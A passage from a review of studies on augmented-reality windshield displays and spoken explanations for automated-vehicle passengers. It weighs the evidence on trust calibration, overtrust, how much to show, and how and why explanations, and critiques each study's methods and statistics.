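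Predictions might still help passengers if they were more accurate or the display were sparser, since this network made errors and the arrows crowded the picture. Colley and colleagues point out that trust had averaged 5.33 in their earlier virtual-reality study of pedestrian intentions, against about 3 in this one. But the figures can't be compared directly, because the 2022 study used a five-point scale for trust, on which 5.33 is impossible.

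Showing the vehicle's own path also lowered trust, from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5. This compares all the groups that saw the path with all those that did not; no two of the eight individual groups differed significantly. On its own, the path made the reasons for the vehicle's behaviour seem less clear, but when viewers also saw silhouettes of what the vehicle had detected, the path made those reasons seem clearer. This fits the earlier scene with the cyclist and the parked van, in which the strip alone did not explain the braking.

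Almost no version scored significantly better than the film without graphics. Colley and colleagues considered whether participants' trust might already have been calibrated, or whether participants might have relied on a vehicle they didn't understand. The researchers favoured the second explanation, overtrust, because participants reported only a medium interest in automated vehicles and probably knew little about how the vehicles work. The researchers also cited the ratings that fell once the graphics exposed the software's mistakes.

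The evidence for overtrust is suggestive at best. Participants were judging an imagined vehicle whose path someone had drawn by hand, so their trust could not be compared with an actual record of reliability. If they had been overestimating the vehicle's ability to recognise objects, visible errors should have corrected them, but the silhouettes, which also flickered and contained errors, did not lower the ratings for recognising pedestrians. Clutter explains the poor results for prediction about as well as overtrust does.

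Passengers can misread a colour as a warning. In one interface, the silhouettes of pedestrians and cyclists were red, those of vehicles blue and those of signposts yellow, regardless of danger. One participant liked the red because it was "signaling that the car perceived them as a risk". That reading would have been right in the interface of Morra and colleagues, but here red also marked pedestrians who were never going to come near the car. Müller and colleagues avoided the problem by marking vehicles in purple, which has no established meaning on the road.

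### What passengers miss when a graphic disappears

Müller and colleagues instead started with a full display and removed one kind of graphic at a time. They studied connected driving, in which roadside sensors send a vehicle data about traffic its own sensors can't detect. Eighteen employees and interns of the car-parts supplier Bosch sat in a mock-up of a car facing a seven-metre-wide screen and watched films of a real junction through a HoloLens, an AR headset. In one scene, the vehicle turned right without stopping because the data showed that the road was clear. In the other, it merged into a gap between two cars that were hidden from view at first.

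Purple cones floated above other vehicles to mark them, because a box might have covered them. An icon below the cone stood for a car hidden behind a building. Chevrons on the road showed the automated vehicle's planned path, along with its speed and, in the merging scene, the gap it was aiming for. Blue dots above the road and a connection symbol showed where roadside sensors were available.

Without the markers on other vehicles, trust in the turning scene fell from 3.59 to 2.82 out of 5 among the 17 participants with usable answers. Removing the path, speed and gap graphics significantly lowered trust in the merging scene and understanding in both scenes. Removing the information about roadside sensors, which explained how the vehicle got its data, had no significant effect on any measure.

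Müller and colleagues' finding on the planned path contradicts the 2022 online study, in which people who saw the path trusted the vehicle less. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Müller and colleagues explained every graphic in advance and showed each person all four versions, so participants could tell when something was missing and may have rated the display lower. Each online participant saw one version and had nothing to compare it with. The scenes also differed. When a car pulls out into traffic its passenger can't see, the passenger badly needs an explanation, and the display supplied facts that were not visible through the glass. In Ulm's city centre, viewers could see most of what the graphics marked.

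Later literature can obscure this disagreement. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, apparently the 2022 study, found that showing the planned path increased trust, but that study's own figures show the opposite. It also cites research in real vehicles that supports showing both detected objects and the planned path, so the path may well be useful to passengers despite the negative online result.

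Müller and colleagues left out predictions of what other road users intend, reasoning that the uncertainty of such predictions limits their use for increasing trust. A display meant to calibrate trust might include them because of that uncertainty.

### Whether the graphic has to be on the object

A bounding box needs precise registration, and a line of text does not. Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, compared the two in virtual reality, along with other designs. Twenty people took five rides of about three minutes each. On every ride a child ran after a ball, a blind person crossed the road and a dog ran out, in varying order. One ride had no display, and each of the others had one of these:

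- a conventional head-up display with a warning triangle and a short text such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street"
- an AR display that put a turquoise outline around the person or animal, with the same kind of text
- a strip of light below the windshield and side windows that flashed in the direction of the hazard
- a "priority" display that coloured road users according to their type and distance, with the text added in critical situations

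Participants rated every display higher than no display. Trust averaged 3.80 without a display and between 5.41 and 5.69 with one, and perceived safety rose from 4.34 to between 5.76 and 6.21. When asked whether the display had helped them assess the vehicle's intention, participants gave the ride without one 2.10 out of 7, the light strip 5.35, and the three displays with text between 6.10 and 6.20.

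The results hardly differed between displays. Participants ranked the conventional head-up display first and the AR outline second, but the difference was not significant. The priority display, which most resembles a windshield full of coloured boxes, ranked last of the four and took the most mental effort. Colley and colleagues concluded that advanced AR is not necessary for this purpose and that the head-up displays already in cars would do. They added that outlines might still be useful in a crowd, because the text "child on street" does not show which child.

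The study provides little evidence that the outline itself helped. Both the AR display and the conventional one included a sentence giving the vehicle's action and the reason for it, and that sentence may account for most of their effect. An outline without text would have been the closest equivalent of a bounding box, but nobody tested one. The large gap between the displays and no display should also be discounted somewhat, because participants knew before the ride without a display that it would have none, and many probably guessed what the researchers expected.

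The halo effect also appeared here, this time in the vehicle's favour. Participants rated the steering 4.65 out of 6 with the AR outline and 4.00 without a display, although the simulated car drove identically and the outline contained no information about how well it steered.

Colley and colleagues asked participants from how far away the vehicle recognised critical situations. The correct answer was 17 metres on every ride. Participants guessed 4.5 metres on average without a display, and about 9.4 metres with either the conventional head-up display or the AR outline. Both displays had appeared at exactly 17 metres. They reduced the underestimate, but participants still believed that the car recognised a child in the road at little more than half the true distance.

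## Showing everything detected or only what affects the drive

Passengers who think a car detects a child only at the last moment might trust it more if the display marked the child sooner. One way to do this is to always mark everything the car has detected. The alternative is to mark only the road users and signs that currently affect how the car drives.

Suppose a robotaxi passes a primary school at the end of the school day. Forty children are on the pavements, and one is about to run across the road to a parent. A display that marks everything draws a box around each child, so the passenger can compare the boxes with the children outside and see that the car has missed nobody. The child who is about to run already has a box, so the passenger may notice the child in time to expect the braking. A display that marks only what affects the drive shows no boxes until that child steps off the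 kerb, then draws one. The passenger sees immediately why the car is braking, but has had no warning.

The argument for showing everything detected is that it demonstrates what the car can perceive and prepares passengers for what may happen. Showing only what affects the drive avoids covering part of the street with forty boxes and leaving passengers to find the one that matters. Showing more also exposes more mistakes. If each box had a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, at least one of the forty would be wrong 55 percent of the time. Exposing mistakes is mainly a drawback if the display is meant to reassure passengers.

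### Two displays on the same ride

Morra and colleagues compared two versions of their windshield interface. The full display marks all moving road users within 150 metres. They chose this limit because graphics further away would be too small to make out in the headset, and because it is compatible with lidar's range. Even the full display leaves out trees, lamp posts and parked cars unless they become dangerous.

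The selective display marks only cars that are ahead of the vehicle or that cross its path, and it marks pedestrians only once a collision is possible. It shows a road sign only while the sign affects what the vehicle does, so a pedestrian crossing sign may not appear when nobody wants to cross. Both displays show traffic lights and the vehicle's route in the same way.

Thirty-nine licensed drivers volunteered. Morra and colleagues excluded one who suffered from motion sickness, leaving 19 for each display, with an average age of 23.9. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat on a platform that tilted to imitate braking and turning. They rode in the front passenger seat of a virtual car for 12 minutes through a miniature San Francisco. The ride began in light traffic so they could get used to the display. Seven events followed, and the car stopped for a few seconds after each risky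 one, giving them time to think about what had happened.

The researchers recorded skin conductance from the participants' fingers, but equipment failures left them with data from only 30 people. For each event, they measured how far the rapidly changing part of the signal swung in the ten seconds afterwards and subtracted the swing in the ten seconds before. This increase was smaller with the full display (F(1,28) = 4.72, p = .039), so its users reacted less strongly to the same events. Three other ways of calculating the reaction gave the same result (p-values between .005 and .007).

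The questionnaires mostly favoured the full display too. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree):

| Statement | Selective display | Full display | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display informed me before the danger affected the driving | 2.42 | 4.10 | Yes |
| The display helped me feel at ease | 3.79 | 4.68 | Yes |
| The vehicle seemed in full control of the situation | 3.79 | 4.84 | Yes |
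| The display was useful for building trust | 4.16 | 4.84 | Yes |
| The display helped me understand the vehicle's decisions | 4.26 | 4.84 | No (p = .055) |
| The vehicle made adequate decisions | 4.53 | 4.68 | No |
| The amount of information was excessive | 1.05 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Finding information was demanding | 1.00 | 1.05 | No |

After the ride, participants also rated how willing they were to try a real automated vehicle. The average was 4.68 out of 5 with the full display, up from 4.0 before the ride, and 4.05 with the selective one.

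Morra and colleagues conclude that the full display imposes a higher cognitive load but makes up for it with a less stressful ride. Their data show very little of this added load. An average of 2.1 means most people disagreed that there was too much information, and hardly anyone in either group found looking for what they needed demanding or stressful. Participants also rated the amount of information on a scale where 3 meant adequate. They gave the boxes around pedestrians, animals and other obstacles 3.11 with the full display and 2.38 with the selective one, so the selective display was further from adequate. The boxes around cars were a partial exception, at 3.47 with the full display.

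The selective display did better on one element, the lines showing other cars' routes, which participants found more helpful (5.00 against 4.58). It drew these lines only when the vehicle was taking those cars into account, for example to work out who had priority at a junction. The difference is small and comes from one of several dozen comparisons, so it could be due to chance. It is still consistent with the idea that passengers don't need to see the routes of cars that don't affect their own vehicle.

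### Completeness or early warning

The two displays differed in when they showed things as well as in how much they showed. At 50 kilometres per hour, the full display could mark a pedestrian on the pavement 150 metres ahead, about 11 seconds before the car reached them. The selective display showed a box only when a collision became possible, which leaves about two seconds if a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The full display's benefit may have come from the extra seconds rather than from showing everything.

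The separate events give some idea of which explanation is better. Participants rated how dangerous each event was and whether they had noticed the danger before it affected the driving, again from 1 to 5:

| Event | Danger, selective / full | Noticed in advance, selective / full | Skin conductance reaction smaller with full display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog runs across the road | 3.37 / 3.05 | 1.63 / 2.74 | Not significantly |
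| A child throws a ball into the street | 3.05 / 3.00 | 2.05 / 2.79 | Not significantly |
| A car suddenly changes lane at roadworks | 3.58 / 2.42 | 3.00 / 4.16 | Yes |
| A scooter enters the lane in slow traffic | 1.89 / 1.37 | 2.11 / 2.00 | Not significantly |
| A car runs a red light at a junction | 4.21 / 3.42 | 1.89 / 3.32 | Yes |
| A pedestrian crosses while the vehicle is already braking | 1.32 / 1.26 | 3.47 / 4.47 | Not significantly |
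| A pedestrian crosses away from a crossing, in front of the vehicle at full speed | 4.47 / 3.74 | 1.84 / 3.05 | Yes |

In all three events where participants reacted clearly less strongly with the full display, it had also helped them notice the danger in advance. With the scooter, it neither gave them advance notice nor calmed them. Early warning may therefore have been what calmed participants, but the evidence is weak. The scooter barely alarmed anyone, so there was little stress to reduce, and the test of whether the display's effect varied between events was not significant.

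A third display could separate the two explanations. It would show as little as the selective display but mark a pedestrian as soon as the software predicted that the person might step out. In the school street, it would draw one or two boxes instead of forty, several seconds before the child ran. Morra and colleagues similarly suggest that better prediction of people's movements could improve the rules for what to select. Such a display would depend on accurate predictions, however, and could not mark an unexpected dog in advance.

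The experiment also had no group without a display, so it cannot show whether the full display calmed people or the selective display alarmed them. With the selective display, a box could suddenly appear and almost immediately turn red and flash with a warning sound, which might be more frightening than an empty windshield. The two displays may also have differed in sound. The interface plays a pleasant tone when the vehicle detects a road sign, and people with the selective display, which showed fewer signs, were more likely to think there were too few of these tones.

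The full display also highlighted what mattered, by changing the colour of its boxes according to danger and flashing its labels. A display with forty identical boxes might have done much worse.

Other limits affect how far the result extends. Sensing in the simulation was perfect, so the full display had no extra detection errors to show. The participants were mostly in their twenties, and each took only one ride. They reported whether the display had helped them understand, but nobody tested their understanding by asking them to explain a manoeuvre or predict the next one.

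### Whether the vehicle really had more control

The vehicle drove identically in both groups, but people with the full display were more convinced that it was in full control. They also agreed less that it had faced difficulties when something unexpected happened (1.21 against 1.68). Morra and colleagues give the p-value for this second difference as .41 in the text and .041 in a table, so it is unclear whether the second difference, unlike the first, was significant.

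Morra and colleagues explain that the full display let participants anticipate danger, and that participants projected this feeling onto the vehicle. If so, they mistook their own better view of the street for better performance by the car.

On a more favourable reading, the full display corrected a false impression. The simulated vehicle had perfect information about its surroundings in both groups, but someone with the selective display might have wrongly thought that the car noticed a pedestrian only when the box appeared. The full display showed how early the vehicle had detected people, which gave passengers who learned this a good reason to think that the vehicle had more control.

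Neither reading fits the ratings perfectly. If participants had thought the vehicle was better, they should also have rated its skills higher, but the groups hardly differed on whether it made adequate decisions, was smart or drove well. They differed only on control, ease and anticipation, which is closer to what we would expect if people had learned from the display that the car had detected everyone. But the group that gave higher ratings on these also rated the near-collisions as less dangerous, even though the danger was the same for everyone when a car ran a red light and the vehicle had to brake very abruptly.

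The experiment could not show whether this belief was justified, because the vehicle's reactions to the seven events followed a script and there was no failure rate to compare with participants' trust. A better test would give the same display to passengers in a vehicle that drives well and in one that drives poorly. If the full display improves understanding, it should raise trust in the good vehicle and lower it in the poor one, whereas higher trust in both would mean that the display only makes them look competent.

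### How much people want to see

In the first validation test of their trust framework, *To See or Not To See*, Ekman, Johansson and Sochor (2016) compared three ways of showing which objects a car had recognised, each revealing a different amount. Participants wanted neither too much nor too little information. The test used a real car in a Wizard-of-Oz setup at NHTSA level 3, so the participants were drivers rather than passengers.

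This does not necessarily contradict Morra and colleagues. Their full display left out parked cars, street furniture and everything beyond 150 metres, and its users found the number of boxes close to adequate. The display they called complete may have been roughly what Ekman and colleagues would call moderate. The meaning of "moderate" also depends on the range a researcher offers, because people tend to choose the middle of it.

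The right amount to show probably also depends on the street and the person. *Little Road Driving HUD* (Currano and colleagues, 2021) studied how the complexity of a head-up display affects drivers' perceptions of automated vehicles. According to *OptiCarVis* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), the study found that an AR display's effect on situation awareness varied with the complexity of the scene and with people's driving styles. A display that helps on a quiet road may therefore not help at a busy junction. The finding about driving style is harder to apply to passengers, some of whom have never driven.

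Another experiment with drivers supports choosing information by its purpose. *Design of head up display interfaces for automated vehicles* compares four head-up displays that 30 people used in a simulated semi-automated car. Information that helped them stay aware of the situation contributed to better driving, while a larger field of view made little difference. Passengers don't drive, so only the general point applies to them, that adding useful information is different from filling more of the windshield.

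People may want less information when they trust the car more. In *Explainable Automation* (2020), 56 people watched videos from inside an automated vehicle. They rated their trust in each situation and chose which objects an AR display should mark for them to trust the vehicle and understand what it did. They wanted to see less in situations where they trusted the vehicle more.

The study doesn't establish that a display should gradually stop giving information as a passenger gains experience, because it compared situations and people and did not follow anyone over time. A confusing junction may both lower trust and make passengers want more information, without either causing the other. Giving people less information whenever they trust the car more is also risky. Passengers who trust it too much would want little information and get little, although they most need to see the car's mistakes.

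A display that adapts to the situation would avoid part of this problem, since it would show more at a confusing junction even to a regular passenger. Schneider's (2025) doctoral thesis on first-time passengers, *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, reports that participants in a 2023 experiment by Flohr and colleagues preferred information that appeared when the context called for it over a permanent display. This supports showing only selected information, though the display people prefer may teach them less.

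### Letting the passenger ask for more

A car could also show very little and let passengers request the rest. Schneider, Hois and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t fail me! The Level 5 Autonomous Driving Information Dilemma*, tested this with a chat window on the central screen instead of an AR display. In the main experiment, 113 people watched an online film of a five-minute ride. Eight others, too few for statistical analysis, took the ride in a Wizard-of-Oz car.

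The car drove correctly in three situations and made a harmless mistake in three others, when it waited ten seconds for a pedestrian who did not want to cross, stopped behind parked cars it had taken for a traffic jam, and stopped at a picture of a stop sign on an advertising poster. Each time, the chat sent a brief message such as "I have spotted a stop sign." Of the online participants, 69 could then ask for more. They received a photograph of the scene with an orange frame around the relevant object, and in some cases a longer explanation. The other 44 received only the brief message.

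Participants asked for details after 46 percent of the mistakes and 26 percent of the ordinary situations. After a mistake, they were also far more likely to say they would have liked to take over the driving (72 percent against 22 percent). Being able to ask for details did not change this (71 percent with the option and 73 percent without). The option also did not improve the experience or make the car seem more transparent.

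Being able to ask for more information did make people feel more in control. But this result and the finding that people asked for more after mistakes are both weak. Schneider used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction, and neither result would have passed the usual two-sided test. People who found the car more transparent also felt more in control (a correlation of .58), but this doesn't show that adding information increases the feeling of control, because the people who could get more information did not find the car more transparent.

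Schneider and colleagues call the problem an information dilemma. Explanations can improve the ride while the car behaves sensibly, but when the car is wrong, a more detailed explanation, such as an orange frame around a poster, only makes it clearer that the car hasn't detected its mistake.

It is a dilemma for a designer who wants passengers to have a pleasant experience. But if the goal is calibrated trust, the frame around the poster is among the most useful things the display could show, because passengers learn from it that this car can mistake a picture for a sign. The experiment did not measure whether participants' trust became more accurate, so we don't know whether they drew the right lesson or were merely annoyed.

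Schneider suggests that a sudden increase in requests might also alert the company to a failure that the car has not detected, or to a manoeuvre that passengers don't understand. The company would lose this signal if the display showed everything from the start.

### Fitting the display to one person

If people differ in what they want, software could search for the right display for each person. Jansen and colleagues built a system to do this for an imagined level 4 car with a full windshield display. It adjusts 16 settings. Seven each turn one kind of graphic on or off: coloured silhouettes, symbols for pedestrians' intentions, the predicted paths of other road users, the car's own path, outlines of hidden cars, markers for areas covered by roadside sensors, and a panel with speed, time and destination. These seven alone allow 128 combinations. The other nine control size and transparency.

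The method is called Bayesian optimisation. Let *x* stand for one choice of all 16 settings, and *y* = *f*(*x*) for the ratings a particular person would give to that display. The function *f* is unknown, but each ride the person rates provides one more of its values. The software fits a statistical model to the ratings so far and uses it to estimate how the person would rate displays they haven't seen, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then chooses the next display to try, which may be a small change to one that did well or a quite different one whose estimated ratings are still very uncertain.

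The system uses several ratings at once, so there is usually no single best display. Suppose display A scores 2 for perceived safety and 8 for mental workload, B scores 1 and 5, and C scores 1 and 9. A feels safer than B but takes more effort, so neither is better overall. C can be discarded because A is better on both counts. The remaining displays form the Pareto front, and the method tries to find displays that improve on it.

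An online experiment divided 117 people in the United States into six groups. One group saw no graphics, a second saw a fixed display that averaged the choices of eight experts in car interfaces, and a third designed their own. The other three used the optimiser, starting from random settings, the experts' design or their own. They watched the same 33-second ride up to 10 or 15 times and rated trust, predictability, perceived safety, workload, acceptance and appearance after each viewing. All groups also took a three-minute ride on a longer route.

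| Rating | Scale | Experts' display | Own design | Optimised displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | −3 to 3 | −0.25 | −0.70 | 0.74 to 1.32 |
| Mental workload | 1 to 20 | 9.76 | 9.03 | 6.12 to 6.72 |

Trust was 3.04 out of 5 for the experts' display, 3.94 when the optimiser started from random settings, and 3.95 when it started from the experts' design. Acceptance and appearance did not differ significantly, and the optimiser's starting point made no difference.

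The fixed displays did surprisingly badly. Participants rated the experts' display 3.10 out of 5 for predictability, almost the same as no graphics at all (3.08). Averaging the designers' choices partly explains this. If one designer wants a solid line and another a faint one, the average is a half-transparent line that neither chose. People who designed their own display did not feel safer either, which suggests that they could not easily tell from a list of sliders what would help them during a ride.

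The comparison also favours the optimiser. For the optimised groups, Jansen and colleagues used all the ratings on each person's Pareto front, which leaves out the rounds that another round had beaten. People with a fixed display saw and rated it only once. If someone's ratings on one scale were pure noise, the best of ten would still be about 1.5 standard deviations above that person's average. The bias is smaller with several scales, because a round that did well on any one of them can stay on the front, but some of the apparent gain probably comes from picking the better rounds. Repetition may also explain some of the gain, since a ride is likely to feel safer and easier to follow the tenth time.

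A more basic difficulty is that the system always treats higher trust as better, and *f* doesn't include how well the car drives. Even if the car overlooked one pedestrian in twenty, the software would still select the display that made the passenger trust it most. If the silhouettes revealed that the car had missed pedestrians, and the ratings fell as a result, the software would tend to switch the silhouettes off. To calibrate trust, the system would also have to account for the car's measured reliability.

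### Three days of adjustment

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, from July 2026, follows 74 people over three days. Its first day uses the procedure and results of *OptiCarVis*, so the two studies are not independent evidence. After that day, the researchers randomly divided everyone who had graphics into two groups. For one group, the optimiser ran one more round each day, while the other group kept the display they had at the end of the first day. On the second and third days, both groups took the three-minute ride once and rated it.

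With continued optimisation, mental workload fell from 7.3 on the first day to 4.9 on the second and 4.4 on the third, while perceived safety rose from 1.4 to 2.0 and then 2.2. Trust rose more evenly, from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. Without continued optimisation, perceived safety stayed almost the same, and people found their display less useful and less attractive over time. Usefulness averaged 6.29 out of 7 over the three days with continued optimisation and 4.93 without it.

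Both groups had the same treatment on the first day, so any effect of continued optimisation would appear only in how their ratings diverged afterwards. The ratings diverged significantly for workload, perceived safety, usefulness, satisfaction and appearance, but not for trust or predictability. The researchers conclude that continued optimisation improved every rating of the display's performance, including trust. This goes too far for trust and predictability, because a difference between the groups' overall averages may partly have existed from the start.

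One extra round a day also had a surprisingly large effect, given that participants had already done 10 or 15 rounds on the first day. Novelty might explain this, since one group saw something slightly different each day, while the other saw the same graphics three times and may have tired of them. The researchers accept that novelty and repeated exposure probably account for part of the benefit, because workload and perceived safety changed mainly between the first and second days. A third group whose display changed at random would have shown how much of the gain came from better settings and how much from change alone. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) examines exposure over time to graphics that show the car's uncertainty.

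The final displays still differed considerably from person to person. People may want different amounts of information, or the search may have stopped too early, which would leave them with different displays even if their tastes were the same. 10 or 15 ratings are very few for finding the best combination of 16 settings. The daily settings could also have shown whether people kept fewer graphics as they got used to the car, which would have tested the idea that trust reduces the need for information, but these records are missing for part of the sample.

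## Explaining how and why the vehicle acts

A how explanation describes the action the vehicle is taking, such as "the car is braking", and a why explanation gives the reason for it, such as "obstacle ahead". A display that only marks what the vehicle has detected, such as children outside a school, provides neither, because it could look the same whether the car was about to brake or drive straight on.

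The message "obstacle ahead" is worded only as a report of something detected. It works as a reason because it appears as the car brakes and picks out one object from the many the car has detected. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), a study of passengers in automated vehicles, allows for this by defining an explanation as information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome.

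### Whether a flashing box gives a reason

Morra and colleagues call the flashing label on a dangerous object's box a "why" explanation. The label fits the definition above but gives only part of the reason for the braking. It identifies an object, and the passenger has to work out how that object led the vehicle to brake, which takes no effort if the object is a child in the road.

Explaining why the vehicle acts is harder when the reason is a traffic rule. Suppose a robotaxi stops at a green light and the display flashes a box around a vehicle in the side street. A passenger who recognises an ambulance and knows that it has priority will understand the stop, but one who sees only a white van may think the car has misread the light. Passengers also need a how explanation, such as a strip showing the planned path, to know whether the car will brake or swerve.

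Highlighting objects on the road cannot explain everything a vehicle does. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) describes a fictional mother and her 15-year-old son riding in a robotaxi on a rainy street. A display of the surrounding vehicles and everyone's projected movements reassures the mother, but the son, who is learning to drive, still wants to know why the car is moving into the left lane. The car is changing lanes because its route turns left at the next traffic light. People seem to think readily in terms of purpose, as *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports.

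### Why brake rather than change lane?

A why question usually contains an unspoken comparison. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes this idea from Hilton, who wrote that every why question has "an implicit *rather than* built into it". A contrastive explanation addresses the comparison by identifying the undesirable result that the car's alternative action would have had. For example, if a car took road A and any other route would have been slower, the explanation is that it took road A to save time.

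Suppose a robotaxi brakes behind a lorry that has stopped in its lane. It doesn't change lanes because a motorcycle is coming up fast from behind in the next one. That lane looks empty to the passenger, who wonders why the car didn't go around. A flashing box around the lorry wouldn't explain this, because the lorry is an equally good reason for braking and for changing lanes.

| What the passenger wants to know | Answer | What a windshield could show |
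|---|---|---|
| What has the car detected? | A lorry and a motorcycle | A box around the lorry and a symbol for the motorcycle behind |
| How is it acting? | It is braking | A path strip that ends behind the lorry |
| Why is it braking? | The lorry blocks the lane | A flashing box around the lorry |
| Why is it braking rather than changing lane? | The motorcycle would hit it | The rejected path in the next lane, with the motorcycle coming up it |
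| What would it do without the motorcycle? | Change lane | Probably a sentence, since this is hard to draw |

Unlike the others, the contrastive explanation must include the action the car rejected and the obstacle to that action. The obstacle may be outside the view through the windshield, as it is here.

Passengers can also compare the same braking with other things the car might have done. If a passenger asks why the car braked rather than driving on, the explanation is the lorry. A passenger who asks why it braked hard rather than gently needs to know why it didn't react sooner, perhaps because a bus hid the lorry until the last moment. After a jolt, passengers probably ask the second question more often, and a box around the lorry doesn't answer it. A display that offers contrastive explanations has to infer which comparison the passenger has in mind, or let the passenger ask.

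### What Koo and colleagues found with drivers

An experiment with drivers established the distinction between how and why messages. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 Stanford students aged 18 to 27 in a simulator made from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves for about 30 minutes. The car intervened only to brake when a collision was imminent, for instance because a pedestrian stepped into the road. A neutral voice spoke within about a second of the braking.

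Of the four groups, one heard "Car is braking" (how), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (why), a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (how and why), and the fourth heard no message.

Drivers who heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the car higher for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (24.32 against 21.35, F(1,60) = 4.79, p < .05). Drivers who heard only the reason had the fewest negative feelings, scoring 11.75 for feeling anxious, annoyed and frustrated, while those who heard both the action and the reason had the most, at 15.57. The article describes these negative-feeling scores as averages on which higher is better, but they only make sense as sums on which higher is worse. It also reports p < .001 for the interaction, although F(1,60) = 5.90 corresponds to a p-value of about .02.

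Drivers who heard the combined message nevertheless drove the most safely, running over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". The other five measures of driving, which included collisions and speeding, did not differ significantly. Drivers who heard the why message did better only in comparison with those who heard the how message, although the article's abstract also credits the why message with better driving. Compared with hearing no message, hearing only the reason made no difference to how often drivers ran over the edge of the road.

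Koo and colleagues think the combined message made drivers anxious because it gave them too much to take in at once. They did not measure mental workload, so this is an interpretation. To explain the poor driving after "Car is braking", they suggest that hearing the car was acting may have made drivers stop feeling responsible for the steering, which the car never took over. They recommend giving both the action and the reason in critical situations and the reason alone in others.

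### What carries over to passengers

The safety result does not apply to robotaxi passengers, who can't steer off the road. If a "how" message makes people leave the driving to the car, that is dangerous for a driver but appropriate for a passenger. The case against the combined message is also weaker for passengers, because the students had to listen while steering around an obstacle. Passengers have more attention to spare, although those who are reading may still resent the interruption.

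The preference for reasons is more likely to carry over from drivers to passengers. Koo and colleagues suggest that drivers disliked the "how" message partly because they could already feel the car braking, and passengers can feel it too. However, a "how" message several seconds before the car brakes would give passengers time to put down a cup of coffee.

An experiment at level 4 supports part of this. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car. The researchers call them drivers, but they were much like passengers because they couldn't take control during the rides and didn't have to watch the road. Each spoken message gave both a reason and an action, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."

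Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed significantly between rides with and without these messages. Workload was lowest when the message came before the action, though not significantly. Du and colleagues suggest that people who are partly in control become anxious when the car does something they didn't intend, and that this conflict disappears at level 4. They did not test a message that gave only a reason, so their results don't show whether passengers would prefer one.

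### Before or after the action

That experiment mainly tested the timing of explanations. Each person took four rides of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. The car gave no explanations on one ride, explained each action seven seconds beforehand on another, and explained each action within a second afterwards on a third. On the remaining ride, it announced its plan and then asked for permission.

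Trust was significantly higher when the explanation came before the vehicle acted than with no explanation (p = .013), a later explanation (p = .018) or a request for permission (p = .04). When the researchers averaged the rides with earlier and later explanations, trust was not significantly higher than without any (p = .482). Du and colleagues think timing explains why earlier studies disagreed, since explanations in those studies tended to raise trust if they came before the action. They mention a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues in which the car asked drivers to take over and only afterwards explained why. Those drivers felt they understood the system better but did not trust it more.

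Participants rated the car less intelligent when it asked permission than when it only announced its plan, so asking may have made it look less capable. However, when they ranked the four rides by trust at the end, they placed those two rides about level, and above the other two.

The comparison is weakened by differences in the events on each ride. With earlier explanations, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle, avoided a traffic jam and stopped for an approaching police car. With later ones, it passed a parked police car, changed lanes because a truck had stopped abruptly and avoided a hazard. The truck's abrupt stop may have reduced trust regardless of the explanation.

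A seven-second warning is also often impossible. At 50 kilometres per hour a car covers 97 metres in that time, so it would have to detect the problem and choose its response from that far away. It can do this for a planned detour, and often for a police siren. But the actions that most need explaining are often sudden, such as braking when a child steps out between two parked cars, and the car can explain these only as they happen or afterwards.

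### When the ride feels risky

How much an explanation helps people trust an automated vehicle also depends on how risky the situation seems, as Ha, Kim, Seo and Lee found in 2020. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues give weather and driving speed as examples of the risks studied. In a 2025 study of explanation styles, Jin et al. cite Ha's work to support a warning that explanations that give reasons may reveal a vehicle's limitations or fail to calm people under stress, even though they make the vehicle easier to understand and predict.

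A passenger in heavy rain might worry less about why the car is slowing down than about whether it can still detect anything. The message "Slowing down because of poor visibility" explains why the car is slowing, but it also partly confirms that worry. The explanation fails if the aim is to comfort the passenger, although it may bring their trust closer to what the car can do in the rain.

### What people learn from different explanations

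Most of these studies asked people how they felt. *Why Not Explain?* (Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues, 2021) also tested what participants had learned. The researchers recruited 101 people in the United Kingdom for an online experiment, which Omeiza describes in full in his doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022). Participants imagined being passengers and looked at drawings of 24 driving scenes, each with a written explanation underneath. The scenes included ordinary driving, near misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. Traffic kept to the right and some road signs were invented, so British drivers had no great advantage.

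Each participant saw one type of explanation throughout. "Why" explanations gave a reason for what the car did. "Why-not" explanations were contrastive because they gave a reason for what it did not do, as in "We can't continue because a vehicle from the side-road unexpectedly moved". "What-if" explanations gave the outcome of a possible action. "What" explanations were meant to state only the action, so they are the closest to a "how" explanation. Everyone then answered 30 multiple-choice questions about new scenes shown without explanations. Ten were about what the car would do next, ten about who had broken a rule, and ten about which description best fit the scene.

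| Explanation | Participants | Correct answers out of 30 | Rating of the explanations out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

People who had read why-not explanations predicted what the car would do significantly better than each of the other groups, including those who had read plain why explanations. This is unusually direct evidence about mental models, because participants had to apply what they had learned to a new scene. The result doesn't show that every causal explanation helps people predict a vehicle's behavior.
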